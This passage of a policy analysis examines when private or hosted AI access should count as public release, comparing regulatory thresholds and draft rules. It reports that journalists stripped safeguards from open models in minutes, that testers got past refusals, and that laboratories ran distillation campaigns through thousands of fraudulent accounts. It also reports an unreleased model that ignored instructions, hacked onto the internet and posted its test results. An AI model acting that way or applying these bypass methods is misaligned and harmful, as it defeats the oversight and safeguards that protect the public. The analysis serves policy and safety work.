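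Röttger and colleagues recognise that one API customer may represent many users, so they would have chatbot operators report too. They accept that this counts some users twice but expect the effect to be negligible. In this example, it is negligible for the count of people, since counting the ten chatbot companies as users would add ten to 6.6 million. But the resellers' 1,200 duplicates change whether the count of businesses reaches the 10,000 threshold.

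The DSA would give a different result again. Even if all ten chatbots were search engines, the DSA would not add their users together, and the largest would have 600,000, just over 1% of the threshold.

### Cases A to C

Annex XIII is the only one of these rules that counts a model's users. The rest of the table shows what would happen if a release rule used the other tests but counted customers instead of shareholders, users or council members.

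| Test | Case A: 40 vetted, hosted | Case B: a million, hosted | Case C: weights for 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII: 10,000 business users in the EU | Not met, unless the 40 resell widely | Met if 1% of customers are EU businesses | Met only if every firm is established in the EU |
| Section 12(g): 2,000 holders on one day | Not met | Met | Met |
| DSA: automatic admission | Not public | Public | Public only if any firm can sign up |
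| DSA: 45 million monthly users | Not met | Met if customers average 45 users each in the EU | Depends on the firms' own users |
| Brown Act: linked dealings | Separate | Separate | Separate, unless firms work together |

Case A is small under every test that counts customers, but it may not be small under one that counts people, because any of the 40 organisations could put the model into a product with millions of users. Section 12(g)'s method would still count only 40, because it counts the names on a register.

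Case B easily passes most of the thresholds, but a million individual subscribers would fall far short of the 45 million. If the same number of customers were companies, Case B could pass that threshold too, because each company could have many users.

Case C has 10,000 firms, the same number as the lowest threshold that NTIA suggested for widely available weights. NTIA's threshold counted holders of the weights anywhere, whereas the AI Act counts businesses in the Union that have access in any form. If one of the firms is Swiss, only 9,999 count and the presumption under Annex XIII does not apply, although the Commission could still decide that this is enough.

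## How many private instances differ in practice from published weights

A rule that counts customers treats a million hosted accounts as wide access, but those accounts may not have the same effects as a million copies of the weights. The two can differ in who can use the model, whether the developer can withdraw it or monitor its use, whether users can remove its safeguards or otherwise alter it, and whether rivals can copy its abilities, though they differ least on copying. Hosted access often reaches more people than downloadable weights do, and it lets the developer keep controls that it would permanently lose by publishing the weights.

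### Who can use the model

Solaiman and colleagues argue that releasing a model makes it available, but that whether people can use it depends on what it costs to run, how much skill it takes and how well it does what they need. They compared four of the strongest language models of early 2025, using the developers' documentation. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 had published weights, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closed.

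Running DeepSeek v3 locally takes about $256,000 of chips, and running Llama takes at least $200,000. But other companies hosted Llama for about $16 per million tokens of output, so a person would have to generate 12.5 billion tokens before paying as much as the chips cost. Few people generate that much, so it makes sense for most of them to use an open model on somebody else's servers, as they do a closed one. All four models had a chat interface and could be fine-tuned. Solaiman and colleagues did not count users, but these barriers suggest that a simple hosted product reaches more people than a download.

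The largest models have become harder to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Mozilla says the model is open, but most who hold it cannot run it. On a common index of ability, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has little reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

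Published weights can still reach a mass audience, because any company with enough chips can host them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens in August 2026 had published weights. Closed models seem to remain ahead among big companies. According to Mozilla's figures from July, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% used open models.

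So Case D usually includes several services like Case B, run by companies the original developer didn't choose. It also includes people the developer would have turned away. For example, Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it could not enforce such a policy on a file that anyone can download.

### Switching the model off

Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone in June 2026 because its customers had only hosted access. If it had published the weights, the same government order could have stopped Anthropic's own service, but not the copies people had already saved. Solaiman and colleagues note that removing weights from distribution sites can limit who gets them later. Removal helps most in the first hours, before others have re-uploaded the file.

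In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, takes the same view. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. According to AISI, publishing the weights permanently removes these options and creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

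Once a developer publishes weights, it loses control over repairs as well as withdrawal. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards on the hosted model in Case B, the developer can update them for all one million customers at once. In Case D, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, and the people it is worried about have the least reason to switch.

Customers may see the developer's control as a drawback. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a newsletter column, says that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. A firm with its own copy of the weights would have been unaffected. AISI also counts this stability among the benefits of open models.

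### Watching for misuse

A company that runs a model can see how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage used Claude to help run phishing campaigns and to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets. Nobody could write a similar report about a model that people run on their own machines, because no company sees all the requests.

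The same cases show that monitoring can be slow. The espionage group had already taken mail records from at least eight organisations. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A private instance does not solve this problem, because a thief using the customer's key at first looks like the customer.

Anthropic's report covers only the most notable cases of misuse it detected, so it cannot show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was on general sale for only about two months of the period the report covers.

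Who can monitor a private instance depends on how it is set up. When customers reach a model through Amazon Bedrock, the model runs in accounts that its developer cannot enter, so AWS is better placed than the developer to notice misuse. A bank might insist that nobody read its requests at all. The provider would still have billing records and could close the account, but it would know little more about the bank's use than the developer in Case C knows about its firms.

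Many customers have good reasons to keep their messages private from an AI provider. In 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot, of secretly passing its users' questions to Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, one of these users, whom Anthropic judged to be probably linked to the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras was behaving abnormally. A provider that can read such a message can also read a hospital's messages. Running an open model locally prevents this, but it also removes the provider's monitoring.

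### Removing safeguards and making other changes

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, tested the safeguards of open models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's article as carried by the Irish Times, reports that the journalists used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

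The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and one person can download many models. But even a hundredth of that number would be 130,000 people, most of whom needed no skill beyond downloading a file. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* includes Google's reply that the problem affects all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before launch. Those tests measure what a model can do but don't prevent anyone from altering it afterwards.

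Some open models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. When AISI tested another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

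According to the Irish Times article, skilled groups have bypassed the safeguards of the most advanced hosted models. Amazon's researchers did so with Fable 5 within days of its launch. But an attacker has to keep tricking a hosted model, while separate classifiers may catch the requests and the developer can close the gap once it learns of it. With published weights, an attacker has to remove the safeguards only once, and the altered copy then works for everyone who receives it.

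Users may want to change more than a model's safeguards. Solaiman and colleagues compared four models, two of them closed, and all four could be fine-tuned. They warn that fine-tuning can override safeguards even when the customer means no harm. But the provider of a hosted model can refuse a fine-tuning request or delete the tuned model, and customers lose their tuned versions if the provider retires the base model.

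The holder of a copy has no such limits, although large changes are expensive. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 GPUs, which would cost roughly $1 million at $25,000 each. Lighter methods train only a small set of added parameters, and according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* they can adapt a model in hours on a single high-end GPU. Someone who holds the weights can also do some work that hosted services normally don't allow, including safety research that examines what happens inside a model. AISI does some of this research.

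### Copying a model through many accounts

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the only way outsiders can get something like the model itself through hosted access. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but their terms of service usually forbid rivals from distilling those models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic later accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of the largest known campaign, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September Anthropic gave higher counts, including one for Alibaba reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*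 (2026).

| Laboratory accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 with the next two |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See above |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | See above |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
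| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million | 5,380 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If they all came from the 3,500 accounts, each account averaged about one every 100 seconds over 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports limits on selling them chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. American agencies have since backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these firms extracted billions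 of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole operation.

To find the campaigns, Anthropic had to examine many accounts together, as a law does when it aggregates private dealings. It gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own. When variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, the purpose is fairly clear. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, matching internet addresses and synchronised timing. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. If each account had been a private instance whose contents the provider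 had promised not to examine, Anthropic would have had much less evidence.

None of this shows how much the laboratories learned. The counts measure questions asked, and a model trained on the answers might gain a lot or a little. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 1% of the February total and are very unlikely to have reproduced Claude. The American agencies say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost, but "significantly" could mean weeks or a year.

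The answers themselves are probably cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would cost $240,000 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $15 per million tokens, about as much as the chips for running one large open model. The rest of the process is more demanding, because the laboratory needs a reasonably good model of its own to train and, as Anthropic points out, distillation at this scale requires advanced chips. A distiller gets only some of the original model's abilities after months of work, while someone who downloads published weights gets all of them as soon as the download finishes.

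Still, a laboratory that has distilled a model can publish the resulting weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights, and Anthropic warns that distilled abilities could spread through such releases without the original safeguards. Some of what a hosted model can do would then be available to everyone, and no one could withdraw it. This is the best evidence that private access can have an effect similar to release.

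It doesn't show that a large number of customers is enough for a model to be extracted. A million people who each ask for help with a tax return or a wedding speech do not jointly extract a model, because nobody collects the answers they get and trains on them, but one laboratory using twenty thousand accounts might. The campaigns did not depend only on Case B's open sign-up, since the laboratories also reached Claude through cloud companies and resellers. One of the 40 vetted customers in Case A could pose the same danger by secretly working for a rival, although a developer could watch 40 customers more closely.

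Resale is a simpler way for private access to become public. The Free Press Journal reports that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers. They were using Anthropic's model although they had not signed up with Anthropic, and most could not have.

### How long the difference lasts

Even if nobody distilled the hosted model, other developers would eventually publish the weights of equally capable models. After that, the developer's control over the hosted model would make little difference to what the public can do.

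Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he found the first date a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

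The measured lag depends on the date of comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka compares only models that the public could use. METR estimated in May that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones, so the laboratories may have been around five months ahead of any model the public could download.

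Other general estimates are close to his. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's estimate in September was 4.4 months. These estimates generally assume that somebody runs the open model at full size. A person with one GPU has to use a weaker model, so is further behind.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking, the ability that led to the restricted releases of 2026. In mid-2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran models on simulated company networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. One network took 32 steps to break into and take over, which AISI thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI considers the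 network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than short tasks.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months during 2025 and thought the gap was narrowing, but Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's 2026 range, so the trend isn't clear. Open models can still do harm despite a lag of half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions an experiment in which GLM-5.3, the best open model in Barry's comparison, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

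The lag of three to seven months is long enough to matter. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Publishing a leading model's weights on its first day would remove that time. Selling hosted access to a million customers shortens it less, because the safeguards stay on and the developer can monitor use.

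### The argument about marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing weights is the harm that people could do with them beyond what they could already do with closed models, older open models and a search engine. People who favour openness often argue that one more open model adds little risk, since criminals and spies have misused hosted Claude, skilled users can get around a hosted model's safeguards, and thousands of altered open models are already in circulation.

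Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to hosted models. Writing while Fable 5 was offline, he argued that there is little point in fighting over who may use a closed model if open ones have nearly caught up. AISI's results from the same period cast doubt on this. GLM-5.2, which came out that month, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which were older than Mythos Preview. AISI considered Mythos Preview one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump. Uren may have been early by a few months, but the debate was mostly about those months.

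The marginal-risk argument is much stronger for some models than for others. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, and anyone had been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, for almost a month. By that measure, Ergo gave would-be attackers very little they didn't already have, though a general index could miss a particular dangerous skill, so this is not a full safety assessment. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Publishing its weights would have given people a model that scored 31 points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no developer could have cut off their access.

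The main objection is that publishing weights cannot be undone, so a developer that misjudges the marginal risk cannot correct the mistake. Such mistakes are plausible. AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate slightly what open models can do, and Anthropic learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards only after launch. A developer that misjudges the risk of a hosted model faces some embarrassment and perhaps has to take the model offline for three weeks.

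A second objection also concerns cumulative effects, but across releases instead of customers. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added little to what was already available, but together they have added a lot. Defenders of openness can answer that the benefits of release are permanent too, and that a rule against any irreversible step would forbid every open model, including those researchers and small companies rely on.

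The two sides disagree less than they appear to once we specify how the model compares with those people can already download. If better weights are already public, it hardly matters that publishing is irreversible, because the ability already can't be withdrawn. If the model is ahead of everything people can download, irreversibility is a strong reason to treat publishing its weights as different in kind from selling hosted access, however many people buy that access.

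### Where Case C belongs

In Case C, 10,000 firms hold the weights under a contract that bans passing them on. This arrangement falls between the other two large ones in the table.

| | Case B: hosted for a million customers | Case C: weights for 10,000 firms | Case D: weights posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Anyone who can open an account | The firms, and any customers they serve | Anyone with the hardware, or an account with a company that hosts it |
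| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Only if the firms delete their copies | No |
| Can anyone monitor its use? | Yes, whoever runs the servers | Each firm can monitor its own use | Only companies that host it for others |
| Can users remove safeguards? | They can sometimes get around them | Yes, whatever the contract says | Yes |
| Can users alter it? | Within the provider's limits | Yes, subject to the contract | Yes, subject to the licence |
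| Can others copy its abilities? | Partly, by distillation | Yes, by distillation or by copying the file | They already have them |

Case C may reach far fewer people than Case B, but technically it is much closer to Case D. A firm with its own copy can strip out the safeguards, as the journalists did with Llama 3.3, and the developer would not know. Distillation also becomes easier. Alibaba allegedly needed thousands of false accounts to send 151 million requests and had to avoid detection. A firm in Case C could send that many requests to its own copy, limited only by its chips.

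Contracts account for most of the remaining difference between Case C and Case D. The developer knows who the firms are, so it can require them to keep records, accept inspections and delete the weights when the agreement ends, and it can sue any firm that refuses. These powers work well with a bank that has a reputation to protect, but they do little to stop an employee from copying the file to a memory stick. The developer also cannot easily verify deletion, because it can't tell from outside whether a firm has kept a copy.

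If half of the firms run their copies on rented cloud servers, the cloud companies also store the weights, and the developer has no contract with those companies unless it insists on one. Some firms may build the model into services for the public, and a single firm with a popular chatbot could give Case C more users than Case B.

A leak from any one of these holders can turn Case C into Case D. The weights can also be stolen in Case B, but there only the developer and its cloud providers have copies. After a leak in Case C, the developer could still enforce its contracts against the firms, but by then they would be almost the only users bound by any restrictions.

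## Ways to write a release threshold

Lawmakers have to choose which event starts a developer's duties, because a developer with a million hosted customers creates different risks from one with 10,000 copies of its weights in circulation. The event could be the first outside customer, an open offer, a certain number of customers or the handover of weights. Lawmakers could also ignore access and base the duties on what the model can do. Developers will arrange access around whatever wording lawmakers choose, so this section gives an invented one-sentence rule for each option to show its weak points.

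### Any outside customer

> A developer must publish a safety report before it makes a model available to anyone outside its corporate group.

This is roughly California's rule, with an added answer to the question about sister companies. It covers Cases A to D from the first customer or the first upload, so a developer gains nothing by calling its instances private. The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines deployment in almost the same words as California. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

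The rule is too wide when secrecy protects people. Suppose a developer lends a new model to three electricity companies so they can fix flaws in their control systems. Attackers could learn from a public report roughly what the model is good at before the companies finish their repairs. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer postpone publication if it deployed the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". The developer must still send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce by the day of deployment, and must publish it once anyone gets the model without those obligations.

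In Case A, contracts that keep the model secret for security reasons would qualify, but contracts that only keep prices secret would not. The bill doesn't limit how long the delay can last or how many customers can sign. A developer in Case C could therefore argue that it may serve 10,000 firms for years without publishing anything, although officials would know about the model.

The rule doesn't cover a model that only the developer's staff use. A developer could avoid the rule by selling work done with the model instead of access to it. If its employees ran the model on a client's software and sent back a list of flaws, the client would get much of the benefit without using the model. Lawmakers could extend the rule to anyone who receives the model's outputs, but then a company would have to publish a report for using an unreleased model to write its press releases.

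### An offer open to everyone

> A developer must publish a safety report before it offers a model to everyone who accepts its standard terms.

The rule covers Case B from the day sign-ups open, and Case D as well. It does not cover Case A, or Case C if the developer selects the firms. It also covers an open service that attracts only three customers, but this mistake does little harm because a fourth customer could join at any time.

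Avoiding the rule is easy. A developer can keep a waiting list, negotiate each price or accept only registered businesses. Lawmakers could close most of these gaps by looking at what the developer does, as the D.C. Circuit did with radio operators:

> An offer is open to everyone if the developer accepts at least nine in ten applicants, whatever its terms provide.

A developer could manipulate even this rule by encouraging thousands of hopeless applications and rejecting them all, which would bring its acceptance rate below 90%. The rule would also wrongly cover a developer that publishes strict conditions, because only people who meet them would apply. A regulator would have to look at who was turned away and why, which takes longer than checking the date of the first account.

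### A number of customers

> A developer must publish a safety report before 1,000 customers have had access to a model in any 12 months, counting the customers of its affiliates and resellers.

This covers Cases B and C but not Case A. To cover Case D, the rule needs another sentence that treats publishing the weights as passing the threshold, because nobody can count the people who hold them.

Counting related accounts together can lower or raise the customer total. A bank with 60 subsidiaries might count as one customer, while a developer that sells through three subsidiaries with 900 customers each might have to count all 2,700. An anti-avoidance rule needs to add up customers across a developer's subsidiaries. It should count a customer's subsidiaries as one customer only where they share one account.

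The definition of "affiliate" needs care too. The FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies to determine which developers are large, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That is surely a drafting mistake, but the same wording in a customer count would create an easy loophole.

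Any numerical threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If preparing the report costs $500,000 and each customer brings in $10,000 of profit a year, a developer with 999 customers needs about 50 more to recover the cost within a year. That cost would matter little to a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, the bill's minimum for a large developer, but a smaller company might turn customers away to avoid it.

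The number of customers is also a poor guide to danger. A hacking tool sold to 40 vetted firms, one of which has a dishonest employee, is more worrying than a tax assistant used by a thousand accountants. A customer count is a better threshold for duties about a model's wider effects on society, such as bias or dependence on one supplier, than for duties about catastrophes.

### Handing over the weights

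> A developer must not give anyone outside its control a copy of a model's weights until an independent tester has checked what the model can do without its safeguards.

This additional rule would impose a stricter duty, because a developer can't recall weights that have spread. It would cover Case C from the first copy and Case D before the upload, but not Cases A or B.

A threshold that counts any transfer of weights to another party as release would wrongly cover a cloud company that stores the weights only to run the model for the developer. An exception like the GPL's would solve this. The rule would also slow down a hospital that needs a local copy to keep patient records private. That delay may be justified for the strongest models, but not for models weaker than those anyone can already download.

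A developer might avoid the rule by installing a locked server with encrypted weights in a customer's office and claiming that it still controlled the copy. Whether it did would depend on how secure the server was. Distillation is a bigger gap in the rule because it doesn't require a copy of the weights.

The FRONTIER Act has a mild version of this trigger. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report, even if it had been selling hosted access to the model for a year, but wouldn't need anyone's approval.

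California counts unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, and its wording isn't limited to the developer's own copies. If one firm in Case C leaked its copy, the developer would probably have to report the leak within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

### No access trigger

> A developer must tell the regulator within 30 days of finding that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, even if only its own staff use it.

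The rule covers all four cases if the model has the ability, and none if it doesn't. It also covers a prototype that researchers test once and delete, though it probably doesn't need to.

A developer could avoid this rule by testing less, since it can't report an ability it never tested for. The law therefore has to require tests and specify when they must be done. The amount of computing power used in training is a clear trigger, but a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) warns that such criteria may quickly go out of date and may be difficult to update. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves, as American law often does in insurance and financial services. A company could respond by moving its riskiest work to a separate firm, so the definition of an affiliate would matter here as well.

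Several 2026 proposals take this approach at least partly. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would require the same regular summaries of internal risks that California and New York require. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to let a licensed outside body assess how they manage those risks.

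The bill's strongest power applies whether or not a model has customers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

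Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a law on November 30. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the law would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would let the government block models that independent tests showed to be unsafe. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

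### Comparing the options

The table assumes that the model is powerful enough for each rule to apply.

| Rule | A: 40 vetted, hosted | B: a million, hosted | C: weights for 10,000 firms | D: weights posted online | Staff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outside customer | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Offer open to everyone | Missed | Covered | Covered only if any firm can sign | Covered | Missed |
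| 1,000 customers | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered if publication counts | Missed |
| Handing over weights | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Dangerous ability | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act sensibly combines the first, fourth and fifth rows, since they suit different duties. A duty to publish a report can begin when a model gets its first customer, but a power to stop a model would be of little use if it began only then.

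Congress has not settled on an approach. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Other bills keep the older emphasis on deployment. For example, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A Senate draft combines a power to block models with a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

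Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster. States may therefore keep choosing the trigger for a while, although the FRONTIER Act would stop them from adding new transparency duties for catastrophic risk.

### A clause against splitting up access

Rules based on open offers or on numbers invite developers to divide one large service into many small ones. Aereo tried this with antennas, and the Supreme Court decided that separate equipment made no difference. A clause based on that result might read:

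> Separate instances of substantially the same model count together in deciding whether a developer has offered the model to the public or how many customers it has. This applies even if each customer has its own instance or stored copy, customers gain access at different times, or another company supplies them.

The clause applies regardless of motive, unlike the SEC's rule about vehicles that pool investors. A developer with an excellent engineering reason for separate copies would still have to add them up. A bank could keep using its own copy, because the clause changes only the count.

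Without the clause, a developer that sells ten fine-tuned versions of a model to 150 customers each could argue that it has ten models, none of them near the threshold of 1,000 customers. The clause counts them as one model with 1,500 customers, unless the versions are different enough to count separately.

The phrase "substantially the same" makes the clause less certain. Fine-tuning a model on a law firm's memos probably changes it little, but fine-tuning it on thousands of working attacks could change it a great deal. Products that differ in their safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, raise the same difficulty. The clause could deal with this by counting the customers of both products together but requiring separate test results for each set of safeguards.

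A developer could fairly complain of uncertainty, as Justice Scalia did about *Aereo*, and that uncertainty could be expensive. The FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its reporting rules and counts each day as a separate violation. With penalties on that scale, a developer that misjudged its position for 60 days could owe up to $60 million.

A regulator could reduce the risk by ruling on an arrangement in advance and not fining developers who followed the ruling. It could also publish examples, as the European Commission did in its guidelines. A fixed test, such as a 30-day gap between previews, would be more certain, but developers would then know exactly how long to wait.

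Courts may reach a similar result without a special clause if they interpret a law by its purpose. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch urge this approach to the EU's rules for models, so that incidents involving unreleased models don't go unreported. This approach is flexible, but a developer would learn only after a dispute whether the law applies to its model.

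The first option doesn't need the clause, because one customer is enough. The clause also shouldn't apply to the rule about weights, because customers don't possess hosted copies, however many there are.

### Risks behind closed doors

In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. On that view, any threshold that applies only once a model has an outside customer is incomplete.

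Events in 2026 support this. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such cases to an aircraft on a test flight crashing into people who were not on board.

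A release rule might also never apply to the most dangerous models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff consider their companies' internal models too unsafe to release. If the companies agree, those models will have no customers, so duties that depend on having customers will not start.

The usual objections to regulating internal use are that companies should be free to experiment and that the law would burden thousands of harmless tests. These objections support limiting internal duties to models above a high threshold, but they are weak arguments for having no internal duties at all.

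Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, because officials can't easily see what a company does with its own models. Kwon and Casper point out that other industries have dealt with this. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" would be a step toward that kind of oversight, but the evaluators would have to be free to report what they saw.

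### Pilots, tests and the reason to stay internal

An early trigger can discourage caution. If one outside customer is enough to require a full public report, a developer may skip the small pilot and launch to everyone at once. It might also avoid outside testers, but the evaluation exception in California's law and in the FRONTIER Act mostly addresses this, since a laboratory that only tests a model doesn't count toward the threshold.

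The exception helps less with pilots, which often mix testing with ordinary work. But both measures apply only to the largest models, so the burden falls on few companies, and those companies will normally have tested the model before showing it to anyone. The remaining difficulty is reporting on an unfinished product. A developer that changes its model every week during a pilot has to decide whether each change is substantial enough for a new report. The FRONTIER Act would leave the criteria to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to set them.

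A second objection is that duties on release discourage developers from releasing models. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects developers to have more reason to withhold models even without such duties. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and train the model for tasks that its own researchers don't need. Time spent on this slows development of the next model. A safety report probably adds little to this burden, so dropping the requirement wouldn't do much to make companies release more.

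Extending the report to internal use would remove the incentive more directly, because keeping a model internal would no longer avoid the report. Patel goes further and would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, makes a similar proposal and estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September.

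Under a rule like Patel's, a developer would want its model to count as public. Case A should not qualify, while Case B should, even though every customer has a private instance, because a million users would quickly notice many of the model's faults. But a developer could offer its model to everyone on standard terms at $1 million a month and get no customers, so the rule would need to require a minimum number of real users as well as an open offer.

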